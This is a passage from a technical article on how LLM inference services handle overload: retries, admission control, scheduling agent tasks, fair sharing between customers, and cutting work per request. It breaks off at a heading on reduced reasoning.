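The retry budget protects later callers but does not help those caught in the surge. About half of the surge calls still failed, as they did without any remedy. With coalescing, all the surge calls succeeded because each needed only one execution. The backlog was about 182 seconds long and four attempts cover at least 480 seconds, so the client was still waiting, on its second attempt or later, when the answer came.

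Cancellation helps once something else limits the retries. Adding it to the retry budget raised the share of later calls delivered on time from about 82% to 99%, probably because vLLM no longer had to finish abandoned surge calls before reaching new ones.

However, coalescing does not work with immediate cancellation. When vLLM aborted each execution as soon as the client left, retries had no running execution to join, and service did not recover. Waiting 10 seconds before cancelling solved this, since every retry arrived within 3 seconds. With the delay, the proxy never had to cancel anything, so the experiment does not show how well the delay works when many clients leave and don't retry.

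An operator who uses cancellation therefore has to choose between answering on time and answering every call. The retry budget with cancellation lost nearly 400 of the roughly 800 calls in the surge. Delayed cancellation lost none, but it answered some of the surge calls late, along with about 110 of the roughly 1,000 later calls. For a voice assistant, a late answer is usually worthless, so the budget is the better choice. An agent that cannot finish its task without the answer is better off with coalescing.

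The proxy can also combine the two by first looking for a running execution and applying the retry budget only when there is none. With this order, every call made during or after the surge succeeded. When the proxy checked the budget first, it refused more than a thousand retries per run, over half of which could have joined a running execution.

Coalescing is harder to set up than a budget. Every attempt must carry the same identifier and reach the proxy that holds the execution, which may not happen if several proxies share the traffic. In Zhang and Wang's test, OpenAI's Python library did not send such an identifier on its own, but it did repeat one that the caller added.

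### Shorter queues and newest-first service

Limiting the queue is simpler than tracking retries. With a limit of 100 requests waiting or running in vLLM, service recovered as early as the researchers' definition allowed, and almost every call made after the surge succeeded. But only 41% of calls made during the surge succeeded, compared with 52% without a limit, probably because the client paused too briefly between attempts. A rejected call used up its four attempts within about ten seconds, while the surge lasted 107 seconds, and vLLM's error message didn't include a wait time.

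A queue limit of 338, the number of calls Qwen2.5-7B could complete within the 120-second deadline, restored service in only half of the runs. When the queue is that long, the deadline of the last request expires just as the server gets to it. To be useful, the limit has to be well below the number of calls the server can complete within the deadline.

The order in which a service handles requests can also affect whether it recovers. In another test, the proxy passed at most 100 requests to vLLM and held the rest in its own queue, with cancellation on. When it served them in order of arrival, service did not recover, even if the proxy also refused requests that it predicted would miss their deadline. When it served the newest first, service recovered and 93–94% of the surge calls succeeded, though many were late.

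Newest-first service puts the caller who has waited longest last, because that caller has the least time left and has often given up already. This seems unfair, but a caller who retries becomes the newest again and gets another chance. Google's handbook recommends this order for overloaded servers, and Facebook's services switch to it when a queue forms, according to Zhang and Wang.

All these comparisons come from one version of vLLM on one type of GPU, with artificial prompts and usually two to four runs per setting. The client's deadline matters particularly, because if clients waited ten minutes, the same loop could start only once the backlog reached about ten minutes. The tests also did not cover several servers behind a load balancer, where a retry may reach a less busy machine.

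### An overload that needs no retries

The simulated clients in that experiment sent new calls on schedule whether or not the earlier ones had succeeded. An agent normally waits for one answer before it makes the next call. Even so, *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents do not always slow down along with the server and let it recover.

The experiment replayed 216 recorded agent sessions, with 7,108 model calls, on a server running SGLang with one GPU for prefill and one for decode. At 3.3 new sessions a minute, the server used a twelfth of its prefill capacity, and the first token arrived after about 0.2 seconds. The server recovered within twenty minutes from a ten-minute surge of 33%. After a surge of 100%, the typical wait for the first token rose to about a minute and was still that long an hour later. Of the sessions that began in that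 hour, 17 finished in acceptable time, compared with 138 in a run without the surge. This is the 88% fall in goodput mentioned earlier.

The overload sustains itself through the KV cache. The surge adds sessions, and their cached histories together need more memory than the server has. The server evicts some of the histories and has to prefill them again on later calls, which makes calls slower and sessions longer. New sessions keep arriving at the usual rate, so by Little's law, longer sessions mean more sessions at once, which need still more memory. The share of prompt tokens found in the cache fell from 95% to 27%, and prefill work rose more than tenfold, to roughly the GPU's limit.

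To check that the leftover sessions were responsible, in one run Lu and colleagues ended all of them when the surge stopped. Service recovered within two minutes. In an otherwise identical run where they let the sessions finish, the number of active sessions was still rising more than half an hour after the last surge session had ended.

Ending sessions is a harsh remedy because it discards the agents' unfinished work. More cache helps up to a point. In simulations of a server with three decode GPUs, a large extra cache in ordinary memory roughly doubled the load at which the server could recover from a doubling of traffic. Lu and colleagues' system, BASIN, limits how many sessions compete for the cache. On real hardware, a simplified version achieved 1.2 to 1.7 times the goodput of the best existing system they tested.

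Traffic may rarely double for ten minutes at a time. In two production traces from Alibaba, traffic in the busiest ten minutes was 16–49% above the hourly average. In the simulations, surges of 25–50% caused a collapse only when the server was already close to its limit. Still, normal monitoring gave little warning in the real test, because GPU use, queue length and memory all appeared to be at safe levels before the surge.

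### What the client should do

Retries remain useful when failures are rare and brief. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an article in the Amazon Builders' Library, calls retries "selfish" because the client takes more of the server's time to improve its own chances of success. The article recommends exponential backoff, in which the client waits longer after each failure, for example 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds, up to some maximum.

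Each pause also needs a random component, called jitter, so that clients that failed together don't all retry at the same time. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several AI providers, includes a simulation of 100 clients that switch at once to a provider with a limit of 15 requests a minute. If each client retried every second, the provider would receive 6,000 requests a minute. Google Cloud warns that an app whose copies all retry at one-minute intervals can easily receive 20 times its normal traffic while it recovers from an outage.

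Backoff delays load but does not necessarily reduce it. If every call still makes four attempts, the server in Zhang and Wang's experiment receives 2.4 times its capacity in the long run, however long the pauses are. Pauses help if they give the backlog time to clear. With 40% of capacity free, clearing the 182 seconds of work would take 182 / 0.4 = 455 seconds, so a 3-second pause achieves little. For this reason, AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* advises customers to limit the number of retries or the total time spent on them.

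When an error carries a Retry-After header, the client should wait at least that long, since the server has better information about its own queue. But many programs abandon the call if the wait exceeds a limit. OpenAI's Python library does so above 120 seconds, and Zhang and Wang's client copied this rule, which accounted for 40–70% of the later calls lost under the retry budget. An agent working overnight could wait ten minutes, so its developers should set a limit that suits the task.

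Clients can keep retry budgets as well. Google's *Handling Overload* describes a limit of three attempts per request and a rule that retries may make up no more than 10% of a client's requests. In the worst case, the 10% rule keeps retries from increasing traffic more than 1.1-fold, rather than threefold. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a similar quota, which is now standard in the company's client libraries, along with backoff and jitter.

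Google's engineers also recommend that a client retry immediately if only a few servers are overloaded, since the retry will probably reach a different machine, but not retry at all if most of them are. Google's internal servers can estimate which case applies from the number of retries among recent requests, and return "overloaded; don't retry" when the overload is widespread. An outside customer normally can't tell from an AI provider's 503 or 529 error how widespread the overload is, so a small number of well-spaced retries is a reasonable compromise.

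A circuit breaker blocks first attempts as well as retries until a test shows that the service has recovered. *FailureAtlas* recommends one alongside backoff. Amazon's engineer is more sceptical, because a system with a circuit breaker runs in two very different ways, which makes it hard to test, and because the breaker can delay recovery. OpenAI's outage of 4 March somewhat supports this view, since it followed a long pause imposed by a circuit breaker. A breaker prevents useless work when a service is failing completely, but a retry budget is better when the service still answers 70% of calls, because an open breaker would block those too.

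Whatever the method, only one layer of a system should retry. If five layers each make three attempts, one user action can lead to 3⁵ = 243 requests at the bottom, according to the Amazon article. This can easily happen with agents. If the client library, the agent framework and a company gateway each make three attempts, a single model call becomes 27. Google's rule is to retry only in the layer directly above the one that refused. For many agents, that layer is the provider's client library. Retrying there also avoids having the framework restart a whole step, which may repeat actions such as sending an email or placing an order.

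## Which requests should be refused or delayed first?

Limiting retries keeps them from making a surge worse, but during the surge the service still receives more first attempts than it can answer. The operator has to choose which requests to serve, delay or refuse. Engineers call this choice admission control when the service makes it before starting any work. Most servers start with first come, first served, which delays all requests alike and fails them all once the wait exceeds the clients' deadline.

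### When to start refusing

A service can check its memory, its queue or a request's deadline to decide whether to refuse or delay the request. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for spreading requests over many model servers, mainly checks memory. NVIDIA's *Request Rejection (Load Shedding)* explains that a server counts as busy when its KV cache use or the number of tokens it is prefilling exceeds a set limit, for example 85% or 10,000 tokens. If all servers are busy, Dynamo refuses new requests with error 503. Operators who prioritize short waits can lower the limits to 70% and 5,000 tokens, and those who want maximum output can raise them to 95% and 20,000. In version 0.9.0, Dynamo accepts everything unless the operator sets a limit.

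The open-source system llm-d delays requests before it refuses them. Red Hat, which sells a product built on llm-d, described the system's flow control in August 2026. For each server, llm-d takes the higher of two readings, queue length and cache use, and averages the results across servers. When the average reaches a priority level's ceiling, requests at that level and below wait in a central queue until there is room, their time limit expires or the queue is full. Because they wait there rather than inside a model server, a more important request can still go ahead of them.

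The messaging app WeChat detects overload from queueing time alone. *Overload Control for Scaling WeChat Microservices* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes its system, DAGOR, which had then been running for five years. A server considers itself overloaded when requests wait more than 20 milliseconds on average before it starts on them; the usual timeout is 500 milliseconds. Total response time is a worse signal because it also rises when another service is slow. In a test on a service that could handle about 750 requests a second, a version of DAGOR based on response time began refusing requests at 630 a second. Response time is even less informative for language models, because a long answer takes a long time even on an idle server.

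Refusing a request before it reaches the GPU avoids spending a lot of GPU time on work that is wasted if the request times out after prefill. Novotny, Szeto and colleagues (2026), in *CAP-AND-TRACK*, tested a limit on accepted requests at Meta by sending a server about twice as many requests as it could handle. Goodput held steady with the limit, but without it, goodput fell to zero and never recovered, even though the GPU stayed busy. Dropping or cancelling late requests just before they reached vLLM did not help, which fits Zhang and Wang's results on cancellation.

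Early refusal can go wrong if the service decides based on its current load, because a request accepted now may not start decoding until seconds later, when the load is different. *Mooncake* (2024), on the system behind the chatbot Kimi, reports that simple early rejection made the load swing up and down, and that predicting the load reduced the swings.

### Why limits must count tokens

The GPU in the earlier Llama example had room for 35 requests of 12,000 tokens but only 6 of 70,000. If its operator sets the limit at 35 requests, agents with long prompts will need far more memory than the GPU has. If the limit is 6, most of the memory stays empty when prompts are short.

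Answers vary in length as much as prompts do. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling the Unschedulable*, timed 18 requests to a commercial model and found that an answer took about 3.3 seconds plus 19 milliseconds per token. At that rate, an answer of 100 tokens takes about 5 seconds and one of 2,800 tokens takes about 56 seconds.

The service can measure a prompt's length when it arrives, but it has to predict the length of the answer. A rough prediction seems to be enough. In a simulation of heavy traffic by Yuan and colleagues, 95% of short requests finished within 2.1 seconds when the scheduler had no information about length. That time fell to 0.42 seconds with labels from "short" to "very long", and to 0.36 seconds with rough estimates. Exact lengths brought hardly any further gain.

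Counting tokens against a quota after they are used avoids having to guess the number beforehand, but the limit then takes effect late. One of Meta's internal quotas works this way. It lets through too many requests before the earlier ones are counted, then refuses many at once. Near that limit, it typically refused 14% of attempts, compared with 4–5% at an outside provider's limit, even though the chips behind the quota had idle time.

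Counting requests is still useful when they are similar in size. Meta allows 140 requests per server, slightly more than the 128 that fit in a batch. When Novotny and colleagues added a token limit, it shortened the longest delays for a model that classifies posts but did not clearly help one that writes longer text. A service with mixed traffic needs both limits, because many small requests can fill the batch and a few large ones can fill the memory.

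### Finding the limit when capacity changes

A fixed limit becomes wrong when servers fail, when the operator adds servers, or when requests grow. Meta's Cap-and-Track system finds the limit by trial. Its "cap" is the 140-request rule on each server, which answers any further request with error 429. Its "track" is a program that decides how fast to send requests to a group of servers. Every 15 seconds, it checks what share of its attempts the servers refused. If the share was 2% or less, it sends 3% faster. Otherwise it slows down by 1%, or by 15% if more than half of the attempts failed, or by 50% if more than 65% failed. Refused requests go back into a queue and keep their priority.

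The program ignores timeouts. An early version counted them, and when the network was slow for a while, it cut the sending rate even though the GPUs were free.

Novotny and colleagues compared the adaptive program with one that used a fixed rate, set to the full capacity measured beforehand. When they removed one of two servers for ten minutes, 49% of the fixed-rate program's attempts were refused. The adaptive program slowed down step by step and regained full speed within about five minutes of the server's return. With steady capacity, it had no real advantage, completing 108.5 requests a second against 107 for the fixed rate, with more attempts refused (3.8% against 1.1%).

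The method reacts slowly to moderate losses. If 40% of capacity disappears, about 40% of attempts fail, which triggers only the 1% cuts. Since 0.99⁵¹ is about 0.6, the program needs 51 steps, or 13 minutes, to reach the new level. A chat service would have to react much faster, but Meta can accept the delay because no user is waiting. The requests come from systems that analyze posts and live video, and each refused request stays in the queue.

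In a comparison on the same production traffic, Meta needed 39 H100 GPUs with the new system and 68 with the old one. The old system had neither a limit at each server nor an adaptive rate, so the result does not show how much each contributed. On the peak days of a four-day bulk job, the lowest-priority requests waited a median of 6.6 hours on the smaller fleet, compared with half an hour on the larger one.

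### Demoting a few requests early

Operators often keep one group of GPUs for chat and another for jobs that can wait, so one group may be overloaded while the other is nearly idle. *QoServe* (Goel, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) runs both kinds of work on the same GPUs. Each request comes with a latency target. In the paper's tests, a third of the requests were chats that needed a first token within 6 seconds, a third needed a full answer within 10 minutes, and the rest needed one within 30 minutes. When no chat user is about to notice a delay, QoServe processes prompts in larger pieces, which uses the GPU more efficiently.

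Serving the earliest deadline first works well until the server is overloaded. Then it spends its time on requests that are nearly late, which makes the next ones late as well. Serving the shortest first holds up better, but long requests miss their deadlines even when there is capacity for them. QoServe combines the two by giving each request a score and serving the lowest score first:

score = arrival time + latency target + α × remaining work

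The constant α sets how much length affects a request's rank. At 8 milliseconds per token, a chat prompt of 6,000 tokens ranks 40 seconds behind one of 1,000 tokens that arrived at the same moment. When traffic is light, QoServe lowers α to 1 millisecond, and the difference shrinks to 5 seconds.

If a request has missed its deadline or is about to, QoServe demotes it to a separate queue and serves it when there is time to spare. It first demotes requests that the application has marked as less important, such as those from free users. In a test at very high load with all requests marked as important, serving requests in order of deadline made all of them late. Adding larger prompt pieces reduced the share of late requests to 74%, adding demotion reduced it to 26%, and adding the combined score reduced it to 16%, so most of the improvement came from demotion.

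On steady traffic of 35 requests a second, QoServe met all its targets with 10 GPUs, while separate groups of GPUs took 13 in total. In a harder test, traffic switched between 2 and 5 requests a second every 15 minutes for four hours, and the researchers marked a random 20% of requests as less important. Under QoServe, just under 9% of all requests were late, all of them marked as less important. Under first come, first served and earliest deadline first, 82–84% of all requests were late.

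All the late requests therefore came from the less important fifth. More than 40% of that fifth was late, including about 80% of its chat requests. Some demoted requests took up to 65 minutes. That may be fine for a summary somebody will read tomorrow, but a chat user will have left by then. QoServe never formally refuses a request, but an immediate refusal would be better for chat users because they could try again later or go elsewhere.

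### Refusing the longest requests

Yuan and colleagues, who work at the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, tested a policy that does refuse requests. It runs on the customer's side, without access to the provider's inner workings. The policy computes a score from how busy the provider seems, how long the customer's own queue is and how slow the slowest answers have become. At a score of 0.45, it starts delaying long requests. At 0.65 it refuses very long ones, and at 0.80 it refuses long ones too. It never refuses short requests. The researchers call this sequence of steps a cost ladder.

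They compared it with three other rules on a simulated provider under heavy traffic. In the balanced mix, half of the requests were short and a quarter were long or very long. In the heavy mix, 20% were short and 60% were long or very long. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Rule | Balanced mix: on-time answers per second | Refusals | Heavy mix: on-time answers per second | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
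| Cost ladder | 4.3 ± 1.5 | 5 | 1.7 ± 0.8 | 14 |
| Mild rule for everything but short requests | 1.4 ± 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 0 |
| Harsh rule for everything but short requests | 3.9 ± 1.7 | 17 | 2.0 ± 1.3 | 29 |
| Ladder reversed, long refused before very long | 1.4 ± 0.1 | 10 | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 11 |

The mild rule, which only delayed requests, did badly in both mixes. In the heavy mix, the harsh rule did better than the ladder but refused twice as many requests. Their ranges overlap so much that five runs are too few to tell which is better.

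The measure also favours refusals. Judging by the published figures, each run had only about 60 requests, and the score was the number of on-time answers divided by the length of the whole run. A rule that refuses the last few very long requests ends the run sooner, which raises its score. Yuan and colleagues also report completion rates of 100% for runs with refusals, without explaining how they counted the refused requests.

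The reasoning behind the ladder is stronger than these numbers. One very long answer takes as much GPU time as many short ones, so refusing it disappoints fewer people. But the refused question may have been the most important one, because length is a poor guide to importance.

A ladder that sorts requests by the length of the answer would need a different measure for agents. The typical agent call has a long prompt and a short answer, and would count as a medium request, which the ladder never refused. But if the prompt is no longer in the cache, that call may need more computation than any other in the queue. A better measure would also count the part of the prompt that the server has to recompute.

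### Tasks made of many calls

Refusing calls at random is especially bad for agents. If a service refuses half of all calls, a task that needs four calls has a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of succeeding. The service has enough capacity for half of the tasks, so it completes only an eighth of the tasks it could.

The 6% figure holds only if half of the calls still fail after many tasks have given up. If each task stops at its first refusal, the load falls and more of the remaining calls get through. With twice as many four-call tasks as the service can handle, about 30% would then finish, but the service would still spend about 40% of its capacity on tasks that fail later.

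DAGOR avoids this by giving all calls in a task the same priority. When a user does something in WeChat, the first server to handle the request assigns it two numbers, one for the type of action and one for the user. Every further call the action triggers carries the same numbers. An overloaded server accepts only calls above a certain priority, so if it accepts one call from a task, it will probably accept the later ones too. The server also sends this threshold to the servers that call it, and they stop sending calls it would refuse. The user's number changes every hour so that no user always has the lowest priority.

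Zhou and colleagues tested this on a small service under twice the load it could handle. For tasks with two calls, the success rate was about 50% higher than with two older methods, and even with four calls it was close to the theoretical best. When the load mixed tasks with one to four calls, all succeeded about equally often. Under CoDel, one of the older methods, tasks with more calls failed more often. Clients in these tests retried a refused call up to three times, so their success rates are higher than the simple formula would give.

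An agent's task can last for hours, so a priority that changes every hour could stop it halfway. Setting the priority once, when the task starts, would be better. The provider would then need to know which calls belong to the same task. An ordinary API request does not include that information, so the agent's software would have to send a task identifier with each call.

A service can also treat a task as a whole by pausing it. *CONCUR* (2026) proposes a controller that admits, pauses and resumes entire agents depending on how full the KV cache is. A paused agent doesn't get an error mid-task, and the active agents keep their caches. Pausing only helps if the task can wait and nothing it depends on, such as a login session or a booked seat, expires in the meantime.

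### Nearly finished or least served

Once several tasks are running, the service has to decide which task's call to handle next. Suppose ten tasks of four calls each arrive together, and the server handles one call a second. If it always picks the task that has received the least service, the tasks take turns and finish after 31 to 40 seconds, or 35.5 on average. If it instead completes one task before starting the next, they finish after 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 40 seconds, or 22 on average. No task finishes later than it would have by taking turns.

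Finishing tasks also frees their memory and protects work that a late failure would waste. *JS$^2$* (2026) gives priority to agents with few steps left, which it says also reduces the number of calls the server must process together later. If an agent has written a twelve-step plan and is on the ninth step, the system assumes three more. If there is no plan, it estimates the number from similar past tasks.

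But progress is a poor guide to how much work is left. An agent that has made 40 calls may be about to finish or may be stuck in a loop. *Autellix* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends the opposite order. Its system adds up the GPU time each task has already used and serves the task with the smallest total first. Where most tasks are short and a few are very long, a task that has already run for a long time will probably keep running for a long time, so a new task is likely to finish sooner. Agent traffic fits this pattern, as the session lengths in Zheng and colleagues' data showed.

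Autellix handled 4 to 15 times as many tasks as vLLM at the same latency, but most of that gain came from comparing it with a version of vLLM that did not reuse cached prompts. Against a version that did, it handled about twice as many tasks on the simpler workloads. To keep long tasks from waiting forever, Autellix moves a call to the front of the queue when its task has waited too long relative to the GPU time the task has received.

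*Presage* (2026) tested several schedulers on a mix of 60% simple agents, 30% medium ones and 10% complex ones. Tasks took nearly twice as long on average under the best scheduler, Agentix (apparently a later version of Autellix), as under an ideal one that knew each agent's true running time. Good predictions of running time would therefore make tasks much faster, and would also make the case for finishing tasks much stronger.

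*Justitia* (2025) aims to keep the benefits of both. It calculates the order in which tasks would finish if they all shared the server fairly, then runs them one at a time in that order. In the example with ten equal tasks, this gives the average of 22 seconds without making anyone wait longer than under equal turns. In practice, the scheduler has to estimate how much server capacity each task will use, and the order changes as new tasks arrive. *TOPAS* (2026), which presents another scheduler for multi-agent systems, compares it with both least-served-first and a rule that favours later stages, so researchers have not settled on either.

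The case for protecting tasks under way is easier to make when deciding which tasks to refuse than when deciding which to serve next. A task refused before it starts loses only time, but one refused after 200 calls may lose all that work unless it can resume from a saved state. A sensible policy is to refuse new tasks first and to serve the accepted tasks with the least work left. If the remaining work is unknown, the service can prioritize the accepted tasks that have received the least service so far.

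Starting fewer tasks can help on the customer's side too. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), an agent based on GLM-5.3 had to manage a heavy workload within a fixed amount of memory. It scored 44.4% when the tasks arrived gradually and 29.9% when they all arrived at once. When they all arrived at once, the agent took on too many and exceeded its memory in 7 of 15 trials, compared with 2 when they arrived gradually.

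### Who should come first

These rules distinguish requests only by how much work they take. They don't cover whose work matters more, and people disagree about that in ways no benchmark can settle.

A provider can give priority to customers who pay more and refuse or delay other requests first. Paying customers finance the GPUs, and charging for priority helps the provider identify urgent requests. Anyone can call a request urgent, but a customer who pays double to have it answered at the busiest hour probably means it. Some providers sell priority to API customers for this reason. But willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have, so a bank's routine report would go ahead of a question from a volunteer-run clinic. A provider that earns more during shortages also has less reason to add capacity.

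Anthropic's peak-hour limits of March 2026 show how a provider can favour higher payers without announcing a ranking. The company first encouraged off-peak use by doubling the five-hour allowance on most plans outside weekday peak hours, 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, from 13 to 28 March (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). Before the promotion ended, it also made the allowance run out faster during peak hours on the Free, Pro and Max plans. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that an employee explained the change on X after days of complaints. Weekly limits stayed the same, but about 7% of users would now reach a limit they would not have reached before. Pro subscribers were the most affected, and only about 2% of those on the expensive Max 20x plan would notice.

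Such a limit applies regardless of a request's purpose, so a student with an exam at noon loses the same share of their allowance as a hobbyist who could easily wait. But it gives those who can wait a reason to do so, which matters most for long agent jobs. *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026) describes planning heavy agent work for right after the weekly limit resets. People can plan around the rules if they know them beforehand, but the March users found out when their allowance was suddenly gone.

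Anthropic later removed the peak-hour reduction for its coding agent Claude Code on the Pro and Max plans and doubled its five-hour limits. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the higher limits to new computing capacity. Vonk dates the doubling to 6 May, about six weeks after the cut. In August, Anthropic warned again that capacity might be tight.

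It seems obvious that a service should delay requests with little at stake first, so that a delay leaves one person bored for a few minutes rather than making another miss a medical warning. WeChat ranks actions roughly this way. Logging in has the highest priority because nothing else works without it, and payments rank above messages. When both had been down for a similar time, WeChat received 100 times as many complaints about payments as about messages.

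This works for WeChat because the company knows what each action is. An AI provider sees only text and has to rely on what the customer declares. If declaring urgency is free, careful customers will lose out to those who mark everything as urgent. Even WeChat once let its own development teams adjust priorities for their services, but withdrew the option because it was hard to manage and led to errors. Users also found a way to cheat when priority was tied to the login session. People who met an error logged out and in again, which gave them a new and possibly better priority but added more load. WeChat removed this advantage by tying priority to the user's account.

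The same trick would work on a scheduler that favours the least-served task, since a customer could split a long task into several new ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype does not protect against users who modify the software that reports which task a call belongs to. A scheduler that relies on an agent's own plan would reward customers whose agents write short plans.

A provider can discourage false claims of urgency by limiting how many urgent requests each customer gets, or by charging for them and refunding the fee in verified emergencies. The default priority also matters. In WeChat, any action missing from a short central list gets the lowest priority. In llm-d, a request without a label gets priority 0, and the system may shed only requests below 0. That is reasonable inside a company where one team assigns the labels, but few competing customers would give their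 own requests a negative priority.

**Services should delay background agents before people.** A person waiting at a screen loses time with every second of delay, but an agent sorting documents overnight can finish an hour late without harm. Agents also send much larger prompts, so delaying one agent can make room for many people. This is probably the easiest priority to defend, and Meta's results show how much hardware it can save.

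A person may be waiting on an agent's call. Someone who asks a coding agent to fix a broken website is waiting just as much as someone in a chat window, and the agent may need 39 calls to fix it. If each call goes to the back of the queue, the person waits 39 times. A background agent's work may also be urgent, such as watching for fraud or a failing machine. A deadline is therefore a better measure of urgency than whether a request comes from a human or an agent, though customers can exaggerate deadlines too.

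Work that can wait also needs some guarantee that it will get done. At Meta, a request gains no priority as it gets older. Over the last three days of the bulk job, the two lowest priority groups met their time goals for only 44–55% of requests. A service can prevent this by raising the priority of old requests or by reserving part of its capacity for the lowest group, though other requests will then wait somewhat longer.

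A service can treat all customers equally. The provider then doesn't have to judge anyone's needs, and a customer whose agent runs out of control mostly harms themselves. The result depends on what the service divides equally. llm-d can let customers at the same priority level take turns, one request each. In Red Hat's test, a customer who sent a sudden burst waited much longer than the others, as intended. But if one customer sends prompts of 70,000 tokens and another sends prompts of 1,000, equal turns give the first customer 70 times as many tokens.

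Token-based fair sharing corrects this. The service keeps a running total of the tokens each customer has used and next serves the waiting customer with the lowest total. In the example, the second customer could send 70 short prompts for every long one from the first. If no one else is using the server, the first customer can still use all of it. Cached tokens take little computation and make up most of agents' input, so the service should count them at less than the full rate.

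Sharing capacity more equally between short and long requests need not slow them much. Yuan and colleagues compared three ways of handling a workload in which 70% of requests were long. Under first come, first served, 90% of short requests finished within 10.3 seconds and 90% of long ones within 48.5. Favouring short requests cut their time to 7.5 seconds but raised the time for long ones to 104.6. Alternating between short and long requests gave 7.0 and 56.9 seconds, which was better for both groups than favouring short requests.

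The main objection to equal shares per account is that they give people unequal shares. A hospital with a thousand staff on one account would get as much as one hobbyist, and a hobbyist who opens ten accounts would get ten times as much as the hospital. Providers can give larger organisations larger shares, but then they must decide how large, and the obvious basis is how much the organisation pays.

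## What can a service cut so that it keeps answering?

A service that is short of capacity can also do less work for each request, so that it has to refuse fewer of them. Engineers call this brownout, after the voltage drops that power companies use to dim the lights and prevent a blackout. *Brownout* (Klein, Maggio and colleagues, 2014) proposed that web developers mark part of their program as optional. When the service slows down, a controller skips that part for some requests.

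They tried this on RUBiS, a test version of an online shop, to which they had added product recommendations. For the same number of visitors, the shop needed four processor cores with recommendations on every page and a fifth of one core without them. A number between 0 and 1, the dimmer, sets the probability that a page includes recommendations. Every second, the controller compares the response time with a target and corrects the dimmer:

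new dimmer = old dimmer + (1 − p) / α × (target − response time)

Here α is the latest response time divided by the dimmer, and p is a number between 0 and 1. A larger p makes the controller more cautious. Suppose 80% of pages have recommendations and the response time is 2 seconds when the target is 1. Then α is 2.5, and the dimmer falls to 0.6 if p is 0.5, but only to 0.76 if p is 0.9. When the researchers suddenly quadrupled the number of visitors, the faster controller took 22 seconds to adapt and the cautious one took 66. The faster one also tended to bring recommendations back too soon, which caused new delays.

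Quality was easy to measure in the shop because a page either had recommendations or didn't, and the rest of the page stayed the same. But most of what an AI service can cut affects the answer itself.

### Searches, images and other extras

Some of an AI service's work is like the shop's recommendations. A chat service may suggest follow-up questions or write a title for each conversation, and hardly anyone would miss these for an hour. Published overload experiments seem to have focused on the model's own answers, so the argument for cutting extras first relies mainly on the analogy with web services.

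Image generation is a larger extra that a service can limit or delay while text keeps working, and users can see what has been cut back. Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) note in *BELLMAN* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had to ask users to calm down when a trend for cartoon-style pictures overloaded the company's GPUs.

Web searches are harder to drop because some questions, such as those about today's news, need them. Without a search, the model may answer just as fluently from older training data, and the user can't tell unless the answer includes a note that the search was skipped. The service can instead return fewer results. Search results become part of the prompt, and in the earlier Llama example, 5,000 tokens of them take up about 0.66 GB of KV cache, so returning three results instead of ten saves memory as well as prefill.

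Removing an agent's tools can add load. A coding agent that can't run its tests may make a mistake and need more calls to repair it. The tool list also usually sits near the start of the prompt. If the service changes the list mid-session, the server can't reuse the cache for anything after the change and may have to prefill 70,000 tokens again. Leaving the tool in the list and returning a short message that it is unavailable takes less compute.

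### Freeing memory without changing the answers

If a service is short of GPU memory, its operator may not have to weaken the answers. Large services keep many copies of the same model, and *KUNSERVE* (Cheng, Lai and colleagues, 2026) frees memory by deleting duplicate weights. In the simplest case, two GPUs each hold the whole model. When the KV cache fills up, one GPU deletes the second half of the model's layers and the other deletes the first half. Each request then passes through both GPUs. When demand falls, the GPUs copy the missing layers back.

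For Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model with 28 GB of weights, this gives each GPU another 14 GB, enough for roughly 70,000 tokens of cache. On traffic from the BurstGPT collection, KunServe cut the wait for the first token, measured at the slowest 1% of requests, by a factor of up to 72 compared with vLLM and two other systems. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the factor was 8 to 12. However, KunServe also lengthened the typical gap between tokens by about 16–23% when the model summarized documents.

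Cheng and colleagues measured only speed, which is reasonable because the model still uses all its weights. But KunServe needs at least two copies of the model and a fast network between them, and a failed machine now disrupts the others in its group. KunServe also frees only memory, and splitting the model leaves GPUs idle part of the time, so the method doesn't help a service that is short of GPU time. In an artificial burst that never ended, KunServe lasted 1.5 times as long as vLLM before it also ran out of memory.

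### Shorter answers

A service can shorten its answers, so that each one leaves the batch sooner and frees its memory for the next request. Reddy and colleagues at Microsoft built BeLLMan, a controller that instructs the model to write less when the server is congested. It measures the time between tokens, which rises before the queue grows. When that time passes a threshold, BeLLMan predicts how many words each answer would normally have, reduces that number by 5–20% depending on the congestion, and adds an instruction to the prompt to write exactly the reduced number of words.

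The researchers tested BeLLMan with Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, on eight H100 GPUs. The model summarized research papers under a 22-minute artificial traffic trace that peaked at 2.5 requests a second. BeLLMan reduced the total time per request by a factor of up to eight. During the congested period, the server completed 19% more requests with 25% less energy.

The controller achieved this by shortening answers by a median of only 8% while it was active. The server had begun to fall behind at about 2.4 requests a second, so the peak was only slightly above its limit. If 8% shorter answers raise capacity in proportion, the limit becomes 2.6 and the queue stops growing. By the same reasoning, the maximum cut of 20% would raise the limit to 3. In another test with a peak of 3.5, some queueing returned, though less than without the controller.

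To check quality, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model compare each summary with one written without a limit. The median similarity was 87% while BeLLMan was active and 88% while it was not. The small difference is reassuring, but similarity does not show that either summary is correct or contains what the reader needed. The test also covered only one model and one kind of task, and its thresholds came from an earlier run of the same traffic, which no operator would have.

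Reddy and colleagues suggest not shortening code, where cuts could cause errors, or answers that are already very short. These exemptions cover much of what agents do. The median output in Zheng and colleagues' data is 188 tokens, so a 20% cut would save only about 38.

### Less reasoning

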